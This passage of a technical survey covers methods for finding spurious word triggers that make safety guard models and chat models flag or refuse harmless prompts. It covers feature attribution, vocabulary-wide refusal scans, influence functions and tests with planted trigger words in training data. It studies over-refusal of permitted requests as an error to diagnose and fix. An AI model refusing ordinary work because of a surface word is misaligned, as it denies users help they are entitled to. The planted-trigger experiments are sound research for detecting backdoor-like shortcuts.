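*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) penalises rare words instead, because a word that occurs only a few times can get a high average by chance. The method subtracts λ / log(1 + c) from the logarithm of each word's score, where c is the number of times the word occurs. With λ = 8 and natural logarithms, a word with 3 occurrences loses 5.8 and a word with 1,000 loses 1.2. Raising λ from 4 to 10 replaced 44% of the top 50 words, although the paper describes the method as not very sensitive to λ.

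Even after these corrections, most of the words on the list may be there for good reason, since an insult should raise a toxicity score. One way to remove such words is to have people label a sample as genuine or spurious and train a classifier on the labels, as Wang and Culotta did. Their results suggest that the labels can be reused on similar data. On words from online comments, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73 when it was trained on labels from the tweets instead. On words from tweets, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74 with labels from the comments.

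Wang and colleagues compare datasets so that they don't have to label words. They run the same classifier on two sets of reviews, rescale each set's word scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract one set's scores from the other's. "Great" should matter everywhere, while "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews. The comparison also picks out words such as "delicious", which are genuine signs of sentiment but belong to one subject. The team therefore replaces each remaining word with synonyms and keeps it only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough. In one negative review, changing "bread" to "loaf" made the prediction positive.

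Three annotators judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences containing it. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that they considered spurious.

| Reviews | Word scores alone | After comparing datasets | After testing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

On two of the three datasets, word scores alone were nearly useless for identifying false cues, and on film reviews almost all the improvement came from testing synonyms. The perfect result for kitchen products is less impressive because many of the words were brands and utensils, which obviously don't express an opinion.

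Comparing datasets could also remove the triggers that matter most for a guard. If "kill" causes false alarms on messages from programmers, gamers and gardeners, it will score highly in every dataset, and the subtraction will cancel it out. The method works better for triggers specific to one subject.

Chew and colleagues' method doesn't need a second dataset. It looks for words whose nearest neighbours in the embedding space changed during training. On the same film reviews, annotators judged 53% of its top 50 words to be spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. Different annotators rated the two lists, so the comparison is rough. Both lists are too inaccurate to use without testing each word.

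### Scanning the whole vocabulary

Attribution can score only the words that occur in the texts being examined. A vocabulary-wide scan inserts every word in turn into the same fixed set of texts and records how the model's response changes. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) scanned 71,583 words this way, but it studied refusals by chat models, not the verdicts of guard models. Its results therefore show how well a scan can work, but not which words trigger guard models.

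Generating an answer for every combination would have been slow, so the team used an internal signal as a proxy for refusal. They appended pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", to 96 prompts and compared the model's activations just before it started to answer. The average difference gave them a direction in activation space associated with refusal. They then appended each of the 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, tends to refuse, and measured how far the word moved the activations along that direction. This took about 3.4 million runs.

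The rankings predicted refusals on prompts that were not in the scan. The team ran a second scan on harmless prompts that the model almost always answers, then appended the ten top words to 20 new prompts of the same kind. The refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words.

That result is hard to interpret, however. The top-ranked words are mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. Refusing a prompt that ends in such a word is not clearly a mistake, and it doesn't show how the word affects the model's response in an ordinary sentence.

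A test with synonyms is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that most of the models refused and replaced the highest-ranked content word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 points across eight models, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced a word that the scan had found to have little effect. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right word to replace, because a random suitable synonym reduced refusals by 4 to 24 points and picking the lowest-ranked synonym added only 2 to 8.

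The rankings depend heavily on the kind of prompts used for the scan. Two halves of the 48 prompts gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.95. But the correlation between the first scan and the second, which used prompts that the model normally answers, was only 0.32. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile in the first scan and the 70th in the second. Adding more prompts of one kind therefore makes the ranking more stable without making it valid for other kinds.

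Rankings also differed between models. The other seven models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the team scanned those seven models with only eight prompts each.

Scanning a guard should be simpler than scanning a chat model, since the guard's own score can replace the internal signal. The context mattered a lot for chat models, so the fixed texts should come from the guard's real traffic and include both borderline and clearly harmless examples. Scanning single words will still miss triggers that work only in combination.

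### Guards that highlight their own evidence

Some recent guards themselves output the words behind their verdicts. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) present LEG, a small guard that classifies the prompt and labels each of its words as safe or unsafe. They got the word labels for training from GPT-4o-mini by asking it, for each prompt, both why the prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it rejected the false premise in one of the two questions, and kept only the words that appeared in both answers. This gave them word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in WildGuardMix.

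On WildGuardMix's test prompts, the largest version of LEG scored an F1 of 75.8 for identifying unsafe words. Shapley values, computed for a similar classifier trained without word labels, scored 39.9. But the test's reference labels also came from GPT-4o-mini. If a guard relied on the word "of", an accurate attribution method would give "of" a high score, and the test would count that as an error. The comparison therefore shows that LEG learned which words GPT-4o-mini labels unsafe, not that Shapley values misrepresent which words the other classifier relied on. The 2026 benchmark *TRACE* likewise scores the evidence that guards quote by its overlap with reference evidence, which doesn't measure whether the guards relied on it.

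Islam and Surdeanu also directly tested whether LEG's verdicts rely on the words it was most confident were unsafe, by masking those words. The table shows F1 scores for the verdicts of LEG's largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Words masked | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| One | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| Two | 50.3 | 80.2 |
| Three | 37.8 | 77.7 |

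The LEG paper concludes that the explanations are faithful. The drop in score on Aegis 2.0 when the highlighted words are masked is large enough to suggest that LEG uses many of them, but the paper gives no figures for masking random words, which would also lower the score somewhat. Masking can also remove what made a prompt harmful, in which case even a perfect guard would change its verdict and be marked wrong. On WildGuardMix, LEG still flagged most of the harmful prompts with three words masked, so it must have been using other words as well.

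LEG's design allows for that. The two outputs share most of the network, but LEG doesn't compute the verdict from the word labels, so a word can push a prompt towards "unsafe" while its own label is "safe". Islam and Surdeanu didn't test whether LEG highlights the trigger when it wrongly flags a harmless prompt, which is the important question for over-blocking. On XSTest, which has no word labels, they tested only the verdicts. The largest version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6.4% for the same model trained without word labels. The medium-sized version showed no such benefit.

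One part of LEG's training could even strengthen a trigger, because the penalty for mislabelling a word is larger when the correct label is the word's usual one. If "kill" is unsafe in 90 training examples and safe in 10, the penalty for mislabelling a harmful use can be up to 1.8 times the normal penalty, while the penalty for mislabelling a harmless use is only the normal one. Islam and Surdeanu argue that LEG still learns from context, and the low XSTest rate gives some support to that, but only for the version trained on WildGuardMix.

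Guards that explain their verdicts in sentences raise the same doubt. A separately trained component writes the explanations in *REALGUARD* (2026), and the paper acknowledges that an explanation can help a reviewer without reflecting what caused the verdict. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) found that guards for images and text sometimes reached the right verdict but attributed the harm to the wrong target or category, and that larger models did not reliably fix this. According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), most work on guards that reason in writing still judges them mainly by verdict accuracy. An investigator can treat the words such a guard cites as candidates, like those from any other attribution method.

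### Why attention maps are weak evidence

Most current guards are built on transformer networks. Each layer of a transformer updates a word's representation by mixing in information from other words, in proportions set by the attention weights. An attention map displays these weights as a heat map over the text. It takes little compute to produce, but it is easy to mistake for an account of which words the model used.

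An attention weight doesn't show whether a word pushed the verdict towards "unsafe" or "safe". Wang and colleagues based their word scores on attention and gave every word in a sentence the sign of the overall prediction. In the question about the dragon, which the guard flagged, this would count "dragon" as evidence of harm, although the word lowered the score. They also used weights from the last layer, where each word's representation contains information from the words around it, so a high weight on "dragon" might partly reflect "kill".

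Sundararajan and colleagues also pointed out in 2017 that attention is only one of the routes by which a word can affect the output. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters for refusals in Qwen3.5-4B. Where the answer begins, the model attended no more to a harmful word than to its neutral counterpart. Direct attention to the word accounted for about 1% of the shift towards refusal, while 73% came from later layers of another type, which process each position separately. An attention map would have left out nearly all of the effect. This is one chat model, and a guard might work differently, but an attention map would not show whether it does.

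*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) reports that research on whether attention explains predictions has produced contradictory findings. Attention still worked well as a source of candidate words for Wang and colleagues. After both filtering steps, annotators judged 32% of the top 50 words from film reviews to be spurious when the scores came from attention and 34% when they came from integrated gradients. For restaurant reviews the figures were 56% and 60%. But both lists had gone through the same filters, and the annotators judged whether a word determines the sentiment, not whether the classifier relied on it. An attention map can therefore suggest words, but whether the classifier relies on them still has to be tested.

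## Tracing errors back to training examples

Feature attribution shows which words in an input affected a verdict, but not which training examples led the guard to react to those words. Influence functions give each training example an influence score, which estimates how that example changed a given verdict. If a guard flags "How do I kill a frozen program?", an investigator can use these scores to look for the training examples that pushed it towards that verdict.

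### How an influence score works

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the guard and compare the verdicts. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much compute. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a method from statistics into machine learning that estimates the result without retraining.

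Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Call these weights θ̂. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At θ̂ the slope of the average loss is zero, so the only slope left comes from the extra term, and it equals ε∇L(z, θ̂). The weights move until the average loss pushes back equally hard. How quickly that resistance builds up depends on the curvature of the average loss, which the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes. At the new minimum the two slopes cancel:

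H Δθ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying this shift by the slope of the loss on a test input gives the change in the test loss. Deleting z takes away its 1/n share of the average, so ε = −1/n, and

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A negative result means that the guard would do better on the test input without z. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

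Suppose a toy guard has a single weight, which is the gap between its scores for "unsafe" and "safe" when a prompt contains "kill". Its ten training prompts all contain the word, and eight are harmful. Training settles on a probability of harm of 0.8. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, its slope is 0.8 for a harmless prompt and −0.2 for a harmful one, and the curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For a new, harmless prompt with "kill", deleting one harmful training prompt should change the loss by

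(1/10) × 0.8 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = −0.10.

This model is small enough to retrain exactly, so we can check the estimates.

| Training prompts | Deleted prompt | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 harmful, 2 harmless | harmful | −0.10 | −0.105 |
| 8 harmful, 2 harmless | harmless | +0.40 | +0.588 |
| 80 harmful, 20 harmless | harmful | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 80 harmful, 20 harmless | harmless | +0.040 | +0.041 |

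The estimate is worst in the second row, where the deletion removes half of the harmless prompts. In the larger set, the 80 harmful prompts are together entirely responsible for the false alarm, but no single one has much effect. The same will be true of a trigger that the guard learned from hundreds of examples.

The harmless prompts have four times as much influence as the harmful ones because the guard fits them worse. Koh and Liang describe this effect of poor fit as one way influence differs from plain similarity. The other is the Hessian, which gives an example more influence if few other examples counteract the change it makes to the model. For a classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens, leaving out the Hessian made every training seven look helpful for recognising a test seven, while including it showed that many were harmful.

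### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a guard with 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by estimating the product of H⁻¹ and the test input's gradient through repeated small calculations. They then multiply the result by each training example's gradient. They also add a small constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal because the Hessian of a neural network often has no usable inverse.

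EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes stronger assumptions to reduce computation further. It treats the network's layers as independent of each other and, within each layer, treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it can then invert two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices instead of one with 16.8 million rows.

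Gradient similarity takes even less compute. It drops the Hessian and scores each training example by how closely the direction of its gradient matches that of the test input's gradient.

Even the approximations can be slow. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimate in *IF-GUIDE* that scoring a billion words and word fragments with EK-FAC on a model with a billion weights takes 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. They cut this to 7.5 hours by using lower numerical precision, larger batches and a smaller model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, reports that another approximation, DataInf, is much faster than EK-FAC.

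### Fragile estimates, or answers to another question

Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple linear classifier. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that such estimates can be inaccurate for neural networks. On a tiny dataset of flower measurements, the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 for the same network without it. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also worse for deeper networks, and their accuracy varied a lot with the test input.

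Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the flower experiment 50 times in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and found no significant effect of width or depth. On larger image datasets, however, they too saw the correlation fall sharply as networks grew. They suspect that the retraining check is at fault. Retraining usually starts from the finished weights, and in their larger networks the test loss jumped around during retraining, a sign that the model had left its old minimum. The "actual" change then includes much more than the effect of deleting the example.

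*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) defends influence functions in more detail, splitting the mismatch between their estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the current weights. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the current ones. Developers usually stop training early, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer. The last two parts are actual errors, which come from treating a curved function as straight and from solving the equations approximately. In nearly all the paper's experiments, the first three parts were much larger than these errors.

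They therefore define a different target, which is how the weights would shift if the model had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to their current values. The table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three kinds of "actual" change for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | The new target |
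|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation rests on only 20 deleted examples, so the smaller ones could be noise. The pattern still supports Bae and colleagues' conclusion that influence functions estimate something fairly accurately, but not the effect of deleting an example and retraining. The estimates are good enough to use in looking for suspicious training examples, but finding out how deleting those examples would change the guard still requires retraining it.

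Deleting many examples at once gives clearer results. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, removed the 10% of training examples that most supported each of BERT's predictions and retrained it. On film reviews, BERT's confidence in those predictions fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% after removing a random 10%. On natural language inference it fell by 11.6%, while random removal changed almost nothing. Removing the examples that most opposed a prediction had little effect on either task, but the supporting examples are the more useful ones for explaining a false alarm.

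### Tests on language models

Most current guards are fine-tuned language models with billions of weights. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three influence methods on chat models of that size and found that the methods mostly did not work. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless fine-tuning data and looked for the training example that had most influenced a harmful answer. In another, they planted triggers in the training data and looked for examples with the same trigger as the test input. As a baseline, they used representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations for two texts. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

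| Test | Llama 2: best influence method | Llama 2: similarity | Mistral: best influence method | Mistral: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the data harmful | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 8% of the data harmful | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |
| One planted trigger | 73.0% | 100% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Five planted triggers | 42.6% | 100% | 20.0% | 95.7% |

These tests assume that harmful examples cause harmful answers and that examples with a trigger cause the reaction to it. This is probably true here, but similarity would pass such a test just by finding texts that look alike. It also did worse further down its ranking. With 8% harmful data, its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples on Llama 2 and only 16% on Mistral, while picking at random would find 8%. The paper's claim that similarity identifies nearly 100% in all settings is true only for the top-ranked example.

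*LoRIF* (2026), by contrast, reports a case in which two gradient-based methods traced many queries to one training example that similarity search didn't retrieve. The example is from the training data of OLMo 3, an open language model. In it, the user presents a request for a discriminatory speech as fiction, and the assistant raises safety concerns but then complies. This is a single case, found by looking for examples on which the methods disagreed, so it shows only that gradient-based methods can find examples that similarity search misses.

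In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) first confirmed which training sentences taught a model a property, such as a grammatical feature or a fact. They did this by training one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing that property. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property itself, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method.

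Part of their procedure would suit guards well. They calculate each training example's influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one, then subtract. The effects of anything the two sentences share, such as their topic, should largely cancel out. For a guard, the pair could be a false alarm, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", and its counterfactual edit, which replaces "kill" with "close". Training examples with a large difference in influence would be the ones that made the guard react to "kill".

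### Why a list of examples does not name a trigger

Suppose the ten most influential examples for the frozen-program question are all labelled harmful. Six contain "kill", seven begin with "how", five mention computers and eight are short. The guard could have learned to associate any of these features with harm. The investigator at least has to compare each count with how common the feature is in the rest of the training data. If half of all training prompts begin with "how", seven out of ten is unremarkable.

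Han and colleagues quantified such comparisons. In natural language inference, a model may predict that one sentence follows from another merely because the two share many words. They plotted each training example's influence against its share of overlapping words and fitted a curve. The most influential examples had the most overlap, whether they supported or opposed the prediction. The effect was about a fifth as strong on ordinary test sentences as on sentences written to provoke the error. When they added "not" to the test sentences, the effect of overlap dropped by more than four fifths, and training examples with negation became more influential.

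An investigator could run this test on "kill", but only after suspecting that word. Han and colleagues also caution that finding an artifact (a false cue in the training data) in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

In practice, the training examples that cause an error do not always seem to have the highest influence on it. Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, planted an artifact in the training data of a model that labels names in text. The model learned it perfectly and labelled every word after the artifact as a person. Yet the training example with the highest influence contained the artifact in only 26.3% of cases, so an investigator who read only that example would usually have missed the cause.

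The team then calculated influence for single words and their labels instead of whole examples. The most influential word was always next to the artifact. A nearest-neighbour search over single words also found it.

The 26.3% figure may overstate the problem for guards. A name-labelling model makes a prediction for every word, so an example's total influence mixes the effects of many labels, whereas a guard usually makes one prediction per text. Jain and colleagues also used a rough approximation that left out the Hessian and used only the model's last layer. But the test shows that a known and fully effective trigger can be missing from the top of the list.

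### Finding the influential words inside influential examples

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined influence with feature attribution in a method called training-feature attribution, which finds the influential training examples and then scores the words inside them. One version calculates how much an example's influence would change if a word's embedding changed slightly. Another trains a small classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential ones by their words, then picks out the words with the highest weights. The investigator then counts which words come up most often across many errors.

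The first trial used the film reviews with numerical ratings, and the classifier was known to rely on those ratings. Integrated gradients ranked a number among the top five words in 78% of test reviews. Influence alone, which treated all words in an influential review as equally important, never did. The hybrids did so in 48% to 99% of reviews, depending on which methods the team combined. Someone who doesn't know the trigger in advance has no obvious way to pick the best combination.

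The second trial is closer to moderation. The team trained BERT on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and examined its errors. They read the influential tweets but found nothing they could recognise as a false cue. Feature attribution and the hybrid each produced six candidates, not counting words from a hate-speech lexicon. The team checked each candidate by masking it in the tweets that contained it.

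| Candidate | Found by | Predictions flipped by masking it |
|---|---|---|
| "white" | Hybrid | 33.3% |
| "you" | Both | 13.6% |
| "the" | Attribution | 12.7% |
| "is" | Hybrid | 12.5% |
| full stop | Attribution | 12.1% |
| colon | Attribution | 11.1% |
| "@" | Both | 10.5% |
| "!" | Hybrid | 7.6% |
| "&" | Attribution | 7.1% |
| "trash" | Hybrid | 5.0% |
| a random word | – | 1.8% |

"White" is an impressive find, since masking it flipped 18 times as many predictions as masking a random word. Without it, though, the hybrid's list is slightly weaker than attribution's, averaging 9.8% against 11.2%. Also, "white trash" is an insult, so masking "white" in tweets with that phrase may have removed real evidence of offence, and some of the flips could be correct. The team didn't check whether the masked tweets kept their labels, as a proper counterfactual edit requires.

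Influence did better when the pattern was in the form of a question rather than in a particular word. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the examples that most influenced a wrong answer tended to have the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" The team changed such questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. Scoring the words of a single question would have been unlikely to reveal this problem.

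Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether the methods help people. They planted false cues in film reviews (neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns that predicted the label) and asked nine graduate students to identify the cues. For each method, a student saw ten misclassified reviews and could try new inputs on the model.

| Help provided | Planted cues identified | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
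|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Word scores (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Hybrid | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early, a result poor enough to be convincing even in a small study. The hybrid's lead over word scores is less certain, because there were only nine participants and they also spent more time and tried more inputs with the hybrid. Even with the best method, participants missed more than half of the cues, which were much more regular than most real triggers.

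The hybrid needs a set of test inputs on which the trigger causes errors, and the team calls building this set the biggest challenge. All their models were versions of BERT, and they calculated influence using only the last layer.

### Grouping errors by their causes

Influence scores can also group errors. Clustering by topic splits the false alarms for "kill" among computing, gardening and sport, but all of them may come from the same threats in the training data. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a tool called InfEmbed. It describes each test input by the influence of every training example on it, compresses that list to about 100 numbers, and clusters the results. The errors in a cluster should then have the same cause.

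InfEmbed did better than Domino on 1,219 of the 1,235 image, X-ray and brain-recording cases also used to test Domino. For photographs on which the model relied on a false cue, 55% of a discovered slice's top ten members belonged to the true slice, compared with 45% for Domino. In another set of photographs, InfEmbed grouped misclassified vine snakes with misclassified clocks, which grouping by subject would not have done. The training images that contributed most to these errors all showed a clock hand, which looks a bit like a thin snake.

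The trial on text is less persuasive. A BERT model that sorted news into four topics misclassified 475 of 7,600 articles. InfEmbed found nine slices with at most 10% accuracy, which together contained over 90% of the errors. One slice contained 45 business articles that the model had classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another contained 139 articles about technology companies, which the annotators may have mislabelled.

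Sorting the errors by true label and predicted label might have produced much the same groups. Wang and colleagues show why for the simplest version of their method, which uses only the last layer. The similarity of two inputs is then

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′,

where y is the true label, p the predicted probabilities and x the internal representation of the text. Confident false alarms from a guard with two labels all have nearly the same y − p. How the tool divides them therefore depends on xᵀx′, the guard's own representation, which other slice discovery tools use too. Whether influence from earlier layers would separate one trigger from another is an open question that WildGuard's public data would allow someone to test.

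InfEmbed also lists a slice's "opponents", the training examples that raised its loss the most. In a test with X-rays, the team planted a visible mark in every training image of one age group, and about 80% of the opponents had it. But since the whole group had the mark, the age group might explain the result instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to work out which feature of the opponents raised the loss.

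### Tracing toxic text and unsafe answers

More recently, researchers have traced the output of chatbots and other text generators back to training data, and found the same dilution as Jain and colleagues. Coalson and colleagues trained a small language model on web text, deleted the documents with the most influence on toxic output, and trained it again. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model much worse at ordinary text. Many of the documents had high influence scores because of punctuation and common words.

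IF-Guide subtracts each document's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that common words cancel out. It also scores each word separately, which is possible because a language model has a separate loss for every word it learns to predict. The method selects up to 2% of the training text and trains the model to avoid producing that text. For a model with a billion weights, the share of test prompts that led to at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%. Removing documents with banned words lowered it only to 45%, and removing those that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it to 36%.

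The comparison doesn't isolate the value of influence scores, because IF-Guide trains the model against the selected words while the two filters only delete documents. IF-Guide also lowered the model's accuracy from 51% to 46% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the harmless words in a long unsafe answer obscure the attribution signal. The researchers therefore start from known bad training examples instead of the model's answers. Llama Guard 3 flags candidates, the researchers check fewer than 200 by hand, and they then search for training examples with gradients similar to those of the confirmed bad ones. In one test, they searched for 97 unsafe examples among nearly 42,000. The method detected unsafe training examples better than Llama Guard 3, WildGuard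 and OpenAI's moderation service, by up to 7.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall. In one setting in *DATE-LM*, retraining a model without the 30 examples that attribution ranked highest made it safer than retraining without those chosen by WildGuard and other baselines.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces refusals to badly calibrated pairs in the fine-tuning data, a case closer to over-blocking. It warns that its results inherit any bias in the labels that define "harmful" and "harmless". Anyone investigating a guard model has the same problem, because if the supposed false alarms deserved a flag, influence methods will point to good training examples.

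These methods need some adapting for guards. A guard that learns only to output a label has one loss per training example, so IF-Guide's per-word scoring doesn't apply. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' gradient can still be used because it measures how each input word affects the example's influence. Combining it with the subtraction of a counterfactual edit would give a list of words in the training data that led the guard to treat "kill" and "close" differently. Starting from confirmed false alarms, as Pan and colleagues start from confirmed unsafe examples, should reduce the noise further. Influence tuning, a related technique, uses the scores to retrain the model.

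Influence methods are unnecessary for some triggers. Feng and colleagues found the imbalance behind WildGuard's reaction to refusals by counting labels. Influence methods are more useful when researchers don't know what to count.

### When the training data are secret

For guards trained on in-house data, outsiders can't trace a verdict to its actual sources. If the weights are public, they can still calculate gradients on other labelled text. One small training step of size η on an example z changes the loss on a test input by about

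−η ∇L(z_test)ᵀ ∇L(z),

whether or not the guard has seen z before. Running this over a public dataset shows which examples would make a false alarm worse if the guard trained on them now, and which would help to correct it. It says nothing certain about what the developer's data contained, although examples that strongly reinforce the error give an idea of what to suspect.

An investigator can also train a stand-in guard on public data and calculate influence there. Coalson and colleagues found that toxic words selected with one model worked almost as well for training another, even when the first was several times smaller. The selection also helped when they fine-tuned a model first trained on a different corpus. But each time, they scored text they already had and then trained the target model on it, which doesn't show that a stand-in can reveal what a guard learned from secret data. Even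 with identical data, a stand-in may rely on different patterns from the guard, as BERT and RoBERTa did in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests. The investigator therefore has to use counterfactual edits to test whether a trigger found in the stand-in also affects the real guard.

If the guard is available only through an API, outsiders can use only the tools that work by querying it. The developer could run the full influence calculation and would need only a short list of confirmed false alarms, with their counterfactual edits, to start.

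## Testing the tools with planted triggers and human users

There is no complete list of a real guard's triggers, so an investigator can't tell how many a tool has missed. Researchers therefore plant triggers in a model and count how many the tool finds. They also test whether people draw true conclusions from the tools' output.

### Grading a tool against a known answer

The investigator picks some words that have nothing to do with harm, adds them to training texts so that each word goes with one label, and trains a guard on the result. Inserting the words into new texts then shows whether the guard learned them. Only after that does the investigator run the tool and compare its list with the planted words:

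recall = planted words listed / all planted words,

precision = planted words listed / all words listed.

Suppose the investigator plants 20 triggers and the tool lists 50 words, 12 of them planted. Recall is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 12/50, or 24%. This is far better than chance, since 50 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would include at least one planted word only about one time in ten.

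Both figures can understate the tool's performance. If the guard learned only 16 of the 20 words, the tool couldn't have found the other four, and its recall is really 12/16, or 75%. Some of the 38 unplanted words will also be natural triggers that the guard picked up from the rest of its training data. If counterfactual edits confirmed 10 of them, precision would rise to 22/50, or 44%. Longer lists tend to raise recall and lower precision, so a fair comparison uses lists of the same length for every tool.

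Tools that return groups of texts are harder to grade than tools that return words, because a tool may split one planted slice into three groups or merge two slices into one. The evaluator then has to decide how much overlap counts as finding a slice. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), recall depends so much on this decision that earlier work, including Domino's benchmark, mainly reports precision among each group's top members.

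### Planted words in toxic comments

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested feature attribution with planted triggers. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with texts containing invented marker words that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single marker determined the label. In another, the marker counted only if another special word was present, and in the last, the label depended on the order of two markers.

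The researchers trained one model on each altered dataset and an otherwise identical model on the original. On new texts whose labels depended only on the planted markers, the models trained on original data were 50% accurate. The models trained on altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, so they must have used the markers. Altering the data hardly changed accuracy on ordinary texts.

The table shows precision on the toxicity data, meaning the share of each comment's one or two top-scoring words that were markers. The team tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

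| Scoring method | BERT: one marker | BERT: marker in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one marker | LSTM: marker in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% | 37% | 54% | 56% |
| Gradient times embedding | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 68% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 69% | 50% | 47% | 100% | 71% | 78% |
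| LIME, 3,000 samples | 100% | 59% | 78% | 100% | 85% | 66% |

The best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM. For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text, ranked a single marker first in only 41% of comments. Small details also matter, since averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length cut precision from 99% to about 41%. A reader would then have had to go through 48 words on average to reach the marker.

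But the length of the gradient, like an attention weight, is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word pushes the model towards "toxic" or away from it.

These figures may also understate how useful a weak method can be. A method that ranks the trigger first in 41% of texts could still put it at the top of a list compiled from hundreds of texts, if its wrong picks are spread across many words. Bastings and colleagues scored each text separately, so they didn't test this. They also trained each model only once.

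### Weaker triggers in a newer kind of model

Most current guards are decoders, language models that read from left to right. Neither BERT nor the LSTM in that study is a decoder. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used GPT-2, a small decoder, and a subtler trigger. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, changing only 72 reviews, or 0.3% of the training data.

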